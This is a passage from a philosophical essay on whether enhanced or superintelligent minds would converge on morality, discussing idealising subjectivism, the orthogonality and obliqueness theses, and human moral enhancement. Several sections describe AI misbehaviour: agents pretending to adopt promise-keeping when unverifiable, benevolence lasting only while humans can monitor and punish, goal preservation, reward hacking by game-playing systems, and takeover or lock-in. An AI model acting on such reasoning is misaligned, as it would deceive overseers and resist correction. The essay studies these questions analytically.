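When people investigate something that doesn't depend on them, the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. Seven heads and three tails are the same evidence about whether a coin is fair, whichever came first. A moral realist will therefore say that at least one Martin has made a mistake, even if nobody can tell which. This case is harder for idealising subjectivists, because Martin has two improved selves who disagree about every pig farm in Britain. Showing him everything at once wouldn't help, because he would still have to decide how much his horror should count, which is what the two Martins disagree about. Halving the number of farms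 wouldn't help either, because it would appal them both.

### Can one person compare every life?

Perhaps both Martins know too little. Many subjectivists appeal to a fully informed self, who would know what every possible life is like from the inside. In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that there may be no such self. Sobel later defended idealisation by comparing it with a careful ice cream tasting. But someone can taste twenty flavours and remain much the same taster, and it isn't clear that anyone could learn what many different lives are like from the inside and remain much the same person.

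One of Sobel's examples was life in an Amish community. For someone who grew up there, part of the experience may be not knowing what other lives are like. Martin can't experience this ignorance while remembering his years of television and takeaway curries. He could live each life with temporary amnesia and regain all the memories at the end, but his temperament at that moment would influence how he compared them. Rosati emphasised that people's characters affect what they can appreciate. A shy man who remembers the life of a great party host may remember mainly how tiring it was. Whoever compares the lives must have some character, and someone with a different character might rank them differently.

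An uplifted mind could presumably remember far more lives than a human one and understand them better, but it would still lack a neutral character from which to judge them. This matters less for easy comparisons, since nobody needs to live every possible life to know that being burnt alive is bad, but it is a serious problem if the fully informed self is supposed to settle every question.

### Carlsmith on idealised values

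Joe Carlsmith, whose best guess was idealising subjectivism, has the most thorough discussion of these difficulties. He begins with a machine whose only goal, making paperclips, is written in one part of its program. We could make the machine much cleverer and check that the goal stayed the same. People have no such separate goal, only a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions that idealisation is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. We therefore can't ask for a process that leaves a person's real values unchanged, because on this view their real values are whatever the process produces.

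Greater intelligence might lead to very strange values. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This giant wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which would compute something humans have no concept of. The result wouldn't be conscious. The giant says, without much confidence, that it is a bit like happiness, and also mentions abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the giant tells him this would be a dreadful mistake. Either the giant has seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see, or it has gone mad by his standards, and it isn't clear what would make one answer right.

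The same problem arises without any giants. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic, but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who has only heard about the novel will regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she will think it opened her eyes. Somebody has to decide whether her improved self has read it.

She could decide by her present wishes about how to improve. But people have conflicting wishes about that too, and they can make mistakes. Someone might happily choose a process that locked in all his prejudices on the first day. It is also unclear why wishes about wishes should take priority. If Harriet wants her colleague to fail but wishes she didn't, she has two conflicting desires, and we need a reason to favor the second.

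She could instead decide by the wishes she would have once she had improved. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Some processes would produce people who approve of them, but that is a very low standard. A man brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing. Extra checks don't remove the difficulty. We could have ten copies of him think for a thousand years, and let them take a step only if ten more copies approved it after another thousand years. But any stopping point seems arbitrary, since we could also use a hundred copies or a billion years.

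The second problem is **indeterminacy**, which the two Martins illustrate. Carlsmith is not very worried about it. Some men are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Similarly, it would clearly be a mistake for Carlsmith to devote his life to eating bricks, since none of his plausible improved selves wants to. This reply partly works for Martin too. Both posthuman Martins think that pigs shouldn't suffer, so the bus driver has a good reason to stop buying the cheapest bacon, whether or not killing pigs is wrong. But the two disagree about killing, so they can't tell him whether to buy the expensive bacon.

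Passivity is the problem that interests Carlsmith most. Suppose Martin believes that he should do whatever he would do if he were fully informed, and one day he is fully informed. According to his belief, he should now do whatever he would do in exactly this situation. He is waiting to learn what that is, but he can't find out until he does something.

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing them, throughout the process and not just at the end. He thinks this makes idealising subjectivism much more like existentialism than like an undemanding form of realism. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow such a self. The friend would be learning one more fact about himself, that he would become a Voldemort under certain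 conditions, and he would still have to decide what to do about it.

Imagined selves remain useful as advisers. Carlsmith likes to imagine a ghostly version of himself that can visit any place and time, has unlimited patience, and sees other people's lives as vividly as his own. The ghost isn't much cleverer than he is, which is partly why he trusts it. He also imagines it making copies of itself, inventing new kinds of mind and founding a civilisation. He would defer to the early ghosts quite readily, but as they become harder to understand, he is less and less able to tell whether they have gone wrong. Eventually there would be nothing left to find out that could settle whether to follow them, and he would have to decide for himself.

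This is a good description of what hard moral decisions feel like. But if our choices create our values, it is hard to see what makes one choice better than another. Carlsmith admits he has no complete answer. He points out that we aren't indifferent to these choices, as we would be to a choice between two identical tins of soup. That is true, but the slave owner who wouldn't listen to abolitionists wasn't indifferent either. He too could have met a better-informed version of himself who condemned slavery, and decided not to follow that version. Carlsmith can use his own values to condemn the slave owner, but he can't say the man overlooked an authority he was bound to obey.

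If Carlsmith is right, the claim that Martin's posthuman morality is already present in him is at most partly true. Some of that morality would not exist, even in latent form, until he chose it.

### When the world turns out to be different

Our values also depend on how we think the world works, and a much more intelligent mind might think about it very differently. Martin's aunt Eileen prays every evening for the souls of her dead relatives. If one of them turned out to be alive in Spain, she would take him off her list and continue with the others. But if an uplift convinced her that there are no souls, her concern would no longer apply to anything. Some writers call this an **ontological crisis**, because her view of what sorts of things exist has changed.

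Eileen could stop praying. She could look for the nearest thing to a soul in her new picture of the world, and spend her evenings finishing her late brother's model railway. Or she could decide that she had always really cared about not losing people, and give her savings to medical research. The discovery doesn't determine which of these, if any, is the correct translation of her old concern.

Martin would face the same difficulty if he learned that he had no single self that lasted through time. He pays into a pension, and he won't forgive his neighbour for beating the dog. Both attitudes seem to depend on people persisting. If posthuman Martin makes a copy of himself, both will remember paying into the pension, and his old idea of prudence doesn't determine which of them should get the money. He could divide it, stop caring about pensions altogether, or start to care about everybody's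 old age equally. The last would be a moral improvement by most people's standards, but it isn't the only consistent response.

In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, the anarchist writer William Gillis says he thinks people survive such crises surprisingly well because they aren't unified. The Martin who drinks his morning coffee differs a little from the one who drives the last bus home. Each will react to the news in his own way, and the reactions that work better will influence the rest. Empathy also helps, because people who imagine other points of view keep traces of them.

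Gillis infers that any mind capable of radical science must be open to changes in its values. A machine too rigid to stop wanting paperclips would also be too rigid to cope with the discoveries needed to take over the world. If some values attract minds in general, minds that can change might all drift towards them. His main candidate for such a value is keeping as many options open as possible. This brings him close to the obliqueness thesis, that intelligence influences a mind's goals without determining them.

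Wei Dai doubts whether people can solve the problem. He illustrates it with a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces the robot's everyday picture of the world with particle physics. The new picture contains no coins, so the robot's goal no longer makes sense and it crashes. People don't crash like this, but Dai isn't sure that we have a method for carrying our values over to a new picture either. Getting through a crisis doesn't show that we have one, since Eileen might be cheerful afterwards with values that would once have appalled her.

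I think Dai's doubt is the more serious consideration, because minds that are free to change their values may still end up with different ones. Gillis needs some pressure that leads them to the same values, and he presents the search for such pressures as work still to be done. Keeping options open might well become a common goal, since it is useful for almost any purpose. But it isn't obviously a moral goal, since Ines would have more options if nobody could stop her from using the weak.

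The argument about rigidity is also too hasty. People kept loving their children after learning that children are made of atoms. A machine could likewise keep wanting paperclips after learning particle physics, if it could still tell which collections of particles were paperclips.

### How much agreement should we expect?

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if a whole society reflected in this way. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where they both work, they ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to act on it. They mean people who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. This excludes someone who helps the poor because she thinks it best but wouldn't change course if she learned that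 something else was better.

Several things could prevent agreement of this kind from shaping the future:

- humanity might go extinct;
- evolutionary competition might determine the future, so that nobody really chose it;
- a false but extremely catching idea might take over;
- early decisions might rule out the best futures before people had finished reflecting.

Even if none of these happens, MacAskill and Moorhouse think such widespread agreement looks unlikely. They don't give a probability of agreement, but in a post about the essay MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is 5 to 10 per cent of the best it could be.

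They don't think we can learn much from present agreement. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. People who agree about them today may disagree once technology allows some to pursue pure pleasure and others to pursue the satisfaction of their preferences. Some agreement also comes from conformity. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

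Most importantly, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move much further apart. Two friends who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whichever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. A note to *Convergence and Compromise* models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. In this model, if people reflected for 10,000 times as long, their views would end up about 100 times as far apart.

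The model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together, and its result depends heavily on this. If each walker also moved a tenth of the way back towards some common point at every step, two walkers would typically be about three step-lengths apart after 10,000 steps, instead of about 140. Realists think that moral truth pulls people who reason well together in this way, and some subjectivists think that human nature does, so the random walk without a pull describes what to expect if both are wrong.

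MacAskill and Moorhouse have a different argument against each kind of pull. If realism is true, they think the correct morality will probably strike most people as very strange, so people may avoid learning it, or may learn it and carry on as before. If realism is false, they think ethics leaves too many details open for people to be likely to agree on them all. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters have to agree about which experiences are best, including ones nobody has ever had, and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. If there were ten such questions, with an independent 80 per cent chance of agreement on each, the chance of agreement on all ten would be only about 11 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so one disagreement could lose most of the value.

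They conclude that it is less plausible than people often suppose that humans would agree with one another while aliens and AIs reached different conclusions. Human nature is too weak an influence to settle so many details, and anything strong enough to settle them, such as an overwhelming argument, would probably work on aliens too. So Martin and Ines are unlikely to agree completely unless the alien agrees with them too.

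However, MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very high standard for agreement. Martin and Ines's shared human inheritance might be enough for them to agree that bullfights are wrong, even if they never agree about the best use of a galaxy. Someone could accept nearly everything in the essay and still expect uplifted humans to agree about most cases of cruelty.

One reply from optimists is that moral philosophy is too hard for us. Bostrom compares even our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and a superintelligent adviser might do much better. It could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would remove many factual mistakes and obvious errors of reasoning. But people would still start with different convictions and choose different ways to reflect. Some would ask only for advice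 that took their religion or ideology for granted, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

Other readers told MacAskill and Moorhouse that after reflection they would want other people to get what they wanted too, especially people who are now similar to them. That would bring their values closer together. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that reflection would change everyone so much that this hope resembles a six-year-old's certainty that she and her classmate will be best friends forever. This is a good answer to people who expect to stay alike, but a weaker one to someone who wishes other people well whether or not they are like her, since many people keep that attitude for life. Still, goodwill doesn't settle every dispute. If Martin wants Ines to get what she wants, and she wants to go to a bullfight, he still has to weigh her wish against the harm to the bull.

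*Convergence and Compromise* allows that discovering there is no lasting self might help moral views converge. People who stopped caring about personal identity might become much more impartial. But impartial people can still disagree a great deal. Both of our posthuman Martins care about pigs impartially, yet they disagree about whether to close the farms or fill them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. If a minority reached the correct view and cared enough about it, they could bargain with everyone else. For example, people with ordinary tastes might keep the Milky Way while utilitarians settled the other galaxies. Such a bargain works best when the two sides' goals differ without conflicting. But the Martins want opposite things for the same pigs. One would regard a galaxy of farms as a disaster, and the other a galaxy of empty fields, even if it were far away.

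We could also care less about final agreement. In the April 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader objected to the essay's picture of humanity sailing towards a small island. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect us to miss the island, the reader suggested improving the ship so that society moves reliably into better waters. This advice seems sensible for an uplift too. Martin can correct his mistake about whether pigs suffer without knowing where his reflections will end.

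Moorhouse points to a different disagreement in the same thread. Some people think that a great future must carry on recognisably human values, while others think it must be radically different from humanity today. People in the first group might not be reassured that Martin, Ines and the alien had all reached the same morality if they had agreed on the mirrors.

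## Would a mind that understood morality better also act on it?

Both posthuman Martins think that pigs shouldn't suffer, but this helps the pigs only if the Martins act on it. Ruth went on eating steak for years after she learned to explain why it was wrong. People who write about human enhancement face a practical version of this problem. If a drug or genetic change could improve people, these writers want to know whether it should make people cleverer or kinder, and that depends partly on whether making people cleverer would also make them kinder.

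### Harris against Persson and Savulescu

The philosopher John Harris thinks that better reasoning is the main way to better morals. He observes that much wrongdoing depends on false beliefs. Racists, for example, usually have false beliefs about other races. Evidence and argument can correct such beliefs, and cleverer people should be better at using both. Harris thinks that drugs acting directly on the emotions would be a crude alternative, because good and bad conduct draw on the same emotions. A pill that made Martin less angry might stop him from shouting at cyclists, but it might also have stopped him from shouting at the neighbour who beat his dog. If a treatment made it impossible for Martin to do wrong, Harris would say that Martin had lost an important freedom.

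Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that it would be dangerous to make people cleverer and leave their motives alone. In outline, they argue:

1. It is easier to do great harm than great good. Almost any bus driver could kill forty people this afternoon, but very few will ever have the chance to save forty.
2. Scientific knowledge increases the harm that one person or a small group can do, for instance by creating a new disease.
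3. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and allow more people to use the results.
4. A few people want to do enormous harm, and a few may be enough.
5. Most other people care mainly about those close to them and about the near future, which makes them bad at preventing slow disasters.
6. So enhancing people's intelligence without enhancing their morals would make a catastrophe more likely.

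Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in 10 million would like to kill everybody and one in 100,000 knows how. If the wish and the knowledge are unrelated, a world of 8 billion people contains 800 who have the wish, and the expected number who also have the knowledge is 0.008. If an enhancement let one person in 100 work out how to do it, the expected number would rise to 8. To bring it back to 0.008, better reasoning would also have to lead 99.9 per cent of the 800 to give up the wish. Harris could reply, correctly, that the other 8 billion would get better at catching murderers and curing diseases, but they would have to succeed every time.

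Harris's argument is most convincing for people who behave badly because they are wrong about the facts, as Martin was about pigs. Persson and Savulescu worry more about people who behave badly even though they have the facts right. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) recall Rakić's earlier objection to Harris that cognitive enhancement might bring people to understand that racial prejudice is wrong without motivating them to act on this.

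People's conduct can also be improved without improving their understanding. Savulescu and Persson have described a "god machine", which removes a person's wish to do something immoral as soon as the wish arises. Rakić and Ćirković think "police machine" would be a better name. If Ines lived under such a machine, and it protected bulls, she would lose her wish to buy a ticket without learning anything about bullfights.

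They would prefer voluntary treatments that close the gap between what people do and what they believe they ought to do, which they suspect is the greatest problem in human moral life. They expect that beings without this gap would treat ordinary humans well, partly because they would feel a duty to those who made their existence possible. But a being that always did what it believed to be right would only be as good as its beliefs. Ines, for example, already acts on her belief that the strong may use the weak, and acting on it more reliably would lead her to attend more bullfights.

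### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Humans usually have some sympathy and some wish to be decent, which makes it hard to tell what intelligence contributes to their behaviour. Philosophers who write about artificial minds can imagine an agent that has neither. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claims that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he means something like instrumental intelligence. He allows some minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

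Bostrom warns against judging how much minds can differ by how much people do. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had little in common, but most of us couldn't tell their brains apart, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind could be far stranger than either, and might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island.

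One source of support for the thesis is Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything there is to know about right and wrong without wanting to do anything differently. Many philosophers think Hume was wrong, but Bostrom gives three reasons why the thesis could survive even so:

- A moral belief might motivate an agent by itself, and a stronger desire might still override it. A machine could feel some reluctance to kill people and enough enthusiasm for paperclips to do it anyway.
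- An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it.
- Engineers might build a system that plans superbly but has nothing that resembles human beliefs and desires.

He also allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent who grasped them. But an agent could be a brilliant planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may well be irrational, but he could still plan very well, for example by scheduling his painful operations for Tuesdays.

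These are three good reasons to doubt, as Bostrom does, that intelligence guarantees good behaviour. But only the first describes a mind that understands morality and doesn't act on it. An agent that never acquires moral beliefs doesn't understand morality, and presumably neither does a system with no beliefs at all. So someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still think that real moral understanding always changes what an agent does.

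### Armstrong's construction argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to show that intelligent agents with strange goals could exist in our world. He first sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use. An agent that needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was could hardly function as an intelligent being.

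He then turns to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, whatever that reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation. But suppose it existed, received a reward for every paperclip, and had to design a machine that could exist in our world and would make as many paperclips as possible. With unlimited intelligence, it would presumably succeed. If so, a highly intelligent paperclip maker could exist, even though AIXI itself could not.

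Anyone who denies this has to believe that AIXI would fail, that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive would also fail, and that no alien society, course of training or evolutionary history could produce such a machine. Armstrong considers these claims extraordinarily strong. He finds it least believable that a rich and highly motivated human society couldn't pursue the goal effectively itself. If powerful aliens threatened to destroy the Earth unless we covered it in paperclips, we would probably become good at making paperclips.

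In that story, though, people want to survive, and they make paperclips as a means. It shows that an intelligent group can be good at reaching a goal it thinks is pointless, but not that a mind could fully understand why pointless goals are pointless and still want nothing else. The argument from AIXI has a similar limit. AIXI would give its machine any knowledge of human morality that helped it deal with humans, but if some kind of moral understanding tended to make minds lose interest in paperclips, AIXI would leave it out. Armstrong's argument is therefore a convincing reason to think dangerous minds are possible, but not a reason to think moral understanding has no effect on what a mind wants.

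### Fox and Shulman's three routes

An agent that starts with no concern for others might still acquire some as it becomes more intelligent. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three ways this could happen: the agent might be kind because kindness is useful to it, develop a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that none of these would reliably make a highly intelligent machine benevolent unless someone designed it with that in mind.

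Kant described a self-interested shopkeeper who gives the right change because dishonesty is bad for business. Suppose he could gain £5 by cheating a customer and would lose £100 if she noticed. He does better by being honest as long as the chance of her noticing is more than 5 per cent. If an uplift made him so clever that only one customer in a thousand would notice, cheating would gain him £5 and cost him 10p on average. JoshuaFox (2012) writes in *Benevolence* that kindness is a useful means only between agents of roughly equal power. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Fox saying in a talk that this kind of benevolence depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward. Humans may not be able to do any of these to a superintelligence.

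A far-sighted shopkeeper might make himself permanently honest so that customers could trust him even when they weren't looking. Similarly, Bostrom describes how an agent that could alter its own goals might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify the change, because this would bring it deals it would otherwise miss. If others can't verify the change, the agent does even better by pretending to have made it. An agent so powerful that it needs no deals has no reason to do either.

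People begin by cooperating for their own benefit and end up caring about each other. JoshuaFox credits Kant with describing this shift, and doubts that a sufficiently powerful machine would undergo it. An agent that changes its final goals is usually less likely to achieve its original ones, so it has a reason to keep them.

### Dung's answers to two arguments

The philosopher Leonard Dung explains this last point with a football example. If Martin wants his team to win, he has a reason to keep wanting it, because if he stopped, he might join the other side and hurt the team's chances. Similarly, a machine that wants only paperclips has a reason to go on wanting them, because there will be fewer paperclips if it pursues something else. Dung uses the point to answer the first of two arguments that a superintelligence would have to be moral.

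The first argument is that moral reasoning and intelligence are entangled. Dung finds a version of it in Peter Railton's work, which suggests that people develop their sensitivity to evidence and to moral considerations together. If machines develop the same way, engineers couldn't easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Müller and Cannon's question about the Go program also fits this argument, because if humans can ask whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence should be able to as well.

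Dung accepts that a machine could ask moral questions and that its answers might be better than ours. But the orthogonality thesis is about a machine's goals, not its reasoning. A machine might write the best ethics papers in the world, conclude that paperclips are worthless, and still make more of them, because none of its existing goals gives it a motive to care about that conclusion.

An obvious objection is that humans do change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung has two replies. He suggests that we might compare a machine's final goal with a basic biological drive, since people don't reconsider whether to breathe or eat. This isn't very persuasive, because most of what matters to Martin, such as his hatred of cruelty and his loyalty to Liverpool, isn't much like breathing. (Even eating is open to reconsideration, as hunger strikers show.)

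His other reply is better. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that somebody else has defined. Systems that play video games sometimes discover that they can collect points endlessly by skilfully going round in circles. Because the reward comes from outside the system's own reasoning, it is not obvious how better reasoning could change it. Human goals may not work like this. Dung therefore suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI but not in humans, in which case we could learn little about Martin from his defence of the thesis.

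The second argument combines realism with internalism. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if moral judgements necessarily motivate, it would act on them. Dung answers that internalism only tells us what counts as a moral judgement. Bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but calling a married man a bachelor doesn't end his marriage, and calling a machine's conclusions moral judgements doesn't make them motivate it. Many internalists make a weaker claim, that moral judgements motivate anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

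Defenders of the argument could insist that a machine is ignorant if it answers every moral question perfectly but feels nothing. If it can't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, it doesn't know that killing is wrong, and a mind that surpassed us in every field ought to know that. But on the strict internalist's own view, the machine lacks a motivation, which more facts or faster reasoning wouldn't supply. Dung thinks that to really threaten the orthogonality thesis, someone would instead have to show that a mind can't have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals. He leaves open whether machines could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks regardless of what they were rewarded for.

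### Does rationality include seeing what is worth wanting?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers like Dung draw the line between reasoning and goals in the wrong place. On his view, being rational includes seeing which ends are worth having as well as finding means to them, so a mind vastly better than ours at reasoning in general should be better at both. Expecting it to improve only at finding means would be like expecting it to reason brilliantly about every object in the universe except black holes.

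He compares moral truths with other truths that nobody can observe. To take over the world, a machine would have to know calculus, and it would surely know that a bachelor can't be married. If it can discover truths like these by thinking, he sees no reason why it couldn't discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and that paperclips aren't.

People often reply that they can easily imagine a brilliant mind that wants only paperclips. Bentham's Bulldog points out that they can also imagine a mind that is brilliant at everything except biology, where it rejects evolution, though nobody would expect such a mind in practice. He also doubts Bostrom's suggestion that an overriding desire could keep a mind fixed on its goal, because some people have reasoned their way out of the strong feelings of disgust that evolution gave them.

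He isn't certain about any of this. He gives moral realism a probability of about 85 per cent and the orthogonality thesis about 50 per cent. If the thesis must be true when realism is false, these figures imply about a 59 per cent chance, given realism, that sufficient intelligence would rule out some final goals.

One reader replied by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. A person is procedurally rational if she weighs the evidence and avoids contradicting herself, and substantively rational if she also responds correctly to the reasons there really are. Intelligence is closer to procedural rationality. The reader pictured all possible beliefs as a huge spider's web with many centres, each a perfectly consistent set of beliefs. Reasoning leads a mind along a thread to the nearest centre. If the true centre looks no different from the false ones, a mind that starts in the wrong part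 of the web will never find it. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning makes beliefs consistent but also lets us grasp deep truths we hadn't seen. Street and the optimistic realists have the same disagreement.

But a mind could also know that something is worth wanting and still not want it. A paperclip-making machine would have to correct its mistakes in calculus, because otherwise its factories would fall down, but it could be wrong about the value of paperclips and still make just as many. Bentham's Bulldog assumes that a fully rational mind would pursue whatever it saw was worth pursuing, which is true if we define "fully rational" that way. Another reader pointed out that the assumption then makes the argument circular, because somebody still has to show that a very intelligent mind would be fully rational in this sense. Even so, the argument shows that being able to imagine a clever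 paperclip maker is not a good enough reason to expect one.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that intelligence changes what agents value but doesn't determine where their values end up. She calls this the obliqueness thesis. She rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She also rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that making an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than achieving the goal itself.

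Suppose Ines has tickets for a bullfight in Pamplona. She prefers Madrid to Pamplona, Seville to Madrid, and Pamplona to Seville. A ticket seller offers to swap her Pamplona tickets for Madrid ones, then those for Seville ones, then those for Pamplona ones, charging a euro each time. She accepts every offer and ends up with the tickets she started with and three euros less. Decision theorists call this a money pump. A more intelligent Ines would notice it and change her preferences. But reversing any one of the three would stop the loss, and her intelligence doesn't determine which one she should reverse.

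Taylor thinks intelligence and values can't be independent, because agents tend to acquire consistent preferences as they become more intelligent. New theories about what exists can also disturb old values, as they did for Eileen when she stopped believing in souls. Human brains also don't seem to keep values in a separate part that learning leaves alone while it changes beliefs. Martin's hatred of cruelty, for example, depends on his beliefs about what hurts, the words he has for cruelty, and the arguments he has heard. People who think a lot about ethics sometimes change what they do as well as what they say, and Taylor mentions Singer as an example.

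Her model for this is logical induction, an algorithm that estimates the probability of mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works a little like a betting market in which the traders are computer programs. The algorithm could settle on many different probabilities for statements that can't be proved or disproved from the axioms, but it keeps adjusting those probabilities to fit everything else it has worked out. She thinks an intelligent agent's values may behave the same way.

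Defenders of orthogonality can accept most of this. Taylor agrees that a clever paperclip maker seems possible. Her thesis matters more for an uplift than that possibility does, since we want to know what would probably happen to Martin's values, not just what could happen to somebody's. But it gives us little reason to expect moral improvement. Making Ines's preferences consistent protects her from ticket sellers, but she will still go to the bullfight on Sunday. Taylor says that her thesis doesn't imply that superintelligent machines would be good. She guesses, very roughly, that values are three degrees away from converging completely, on a scale where 90 degrees would mean independence. One reader put the angle at about 60 degrees, and Taylor admits that it isn't clear what such a number would measure.

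### The April 2026 dispute over selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, goes further than Taylor. It concedes that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist somewhere. But it argues that if many minds competed and improved themselves, those that value intelligence and keep their options open should beat those that value paperclips. A paperclip maker has to spend effort on making paperclips, and on working out again what counts as one whenever its picture of the world changes. The argument develops Nick Land's idea that useful means, such as gaining resources and getting cleverer, turn into ends in themselves.

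Small differences in growth rate can matter a great deal in this kind of competition. Suppose two posthumans start out equally powerful. One puts everything into its own growth and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other, Martin, spends some of his resources on sanctuaries for pigs and grows by 2 per cent. After 1,000 years, the first would be about 17,000 times as powerful as Martin. Martin might avoid falling behind by growing as fast as possible for 1,000 years and then building his sanctuaries. The author anticipates this reply and doubts that minds which treat growth only as a means would keep up in the long run. This doubt is less obviously justified than the rest of the argument, because a patient Martin and a mind that loves growth would behave identically for most of that time.

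Several readers thought the essay missed its target. One said that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could build if they understood intelligence deeply, and that competition obviously favours some goals over others. In reply, the author cited a small poll in which 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals have at most an extremely weak relationship. Both have a point, since people do use the modest claim about which minds could be built as if it were the stronger claim that intelligence and goals are barely related.

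Another reader disagreed that a reflective machine would lose interest in its goal once it noticed that the goal was an accident of its training. He knew that his own values were an accident of evolution, and he still cared about them. A third reader doubted that intelligence always wins, since ants do very well without much of it.

The essay treats lock-in as the most serious objection. A mind with a stupid goal would only have to win once if it could then prevent all further competition. The author answers that ruling everything forever would be a hard problem, so intelligence would remain an advantage. That may be true, but a ruler with no rivals could waste some resources and still stay in power.

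None of these outcomes would be good for the bull. If selection works as the essay describes, the surviving minds will care most about becoming more intelligent, and they will be kind only when kindness helps. An uplifted person with real moral understanding might act on it faithfully for centuries and still be outcompeted by someone who didn't.

### Starting with sympathy and guilt

Most of these arguments are about an agent that starts with no concern for others, and Martin isn't like that. Bostrom himself says that a mind made by copying a human brain might inherit the human's motives and keep some of them after it became superintelligent. He advises caution, because the copying or later enhancements could easily corrupt its values.

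If Martin wants to be a decent person, the reasoning about football teams gives him a reason to protect that wish as he becomes more powerful, because he would be less likely to be decent if he stopped wanting to be. Bostrom also notes that agents can have goals about their own goals, such as becoming more compassionate, which give them a reason to change. Many people want to become better without being sure what that would involve, so a moral discovery would help them get what they already wanted.

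The routes to good behaviour that Fox and Shulman thought unreliable for machines also look different for humans, because humans have already been shaped by them. Martin grew up among people who could praise, scold or exclude him, and he now feels guilty even about things that nobody will ever find out. An uplift might put him beyond those people's power, but his guilt could survive if it no longer depends on the threat of punishment. Otherwise, he may behave well only until he notices that nobody can punish him.

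Intelligence can help someone who already wants to do better. Suppose Ruth orders steak on Friday evenings although it troubles her and she wants to stop. A cleverer Ruth would work out that she gives in when she is tired and can smell the grill, so on Thursday she would book a table at a vegetarian restaurant for the next evening. She would be closing the gap between what she judges and what she does, but using purely instrumental intelligence, which could also help someone rob a bank. It would not have helped her give up steak in the years when eating it didn't trouble her, because she didn't want to stop.

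People can use the same reasoning to protect motives we might prefer them to lose. If Ines suspects that thinking carefully about bulls would spoil her holidays, and she has no wish to become a better person, she has a reason not to think about them. A more intelligent Ines would be better at predicting which thoughts to avoid. But she is also fond of her dog and probably cares what her friends think of her, so a moral argument could appeal to more of her motives than it could in a mind that wanted only paperclips.

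Human sympathy also has limits. Persson and Savulescu's point that people care mostly for those close to them applies to kind people too. Martin's sympathy was strong enough to end a friendship over a dog he knew, but it did not extend to pigs he never met. Better information and imagination might change that. But a posthuman Martin would make decisions that affected billions of creatures, and nobody knows whether a feeling that evolved for small groups would grow along with his power, or whether he would have to rely on principle where the feeling fell short.

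Guilt is also unpleasant, and a mind that could edit itself might be tempted to remove it. Deleting his guilt would be much easier for Martin than giving up bacon, and it would be enough if he mainly wants to feel decent. But he has a good reason to keep it if he wants to be decent, because guilt helps him notice when he is failing.

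## Should a person accept an uplift that may change their values?

Martin, a bus driver, has to decide whether to accept an uplift before he knows whether his guilt, or anything else he cares about, would survive it. He makes the decision with his current values, but the posthuman who lives with the result may have different ones.

### Land's pill

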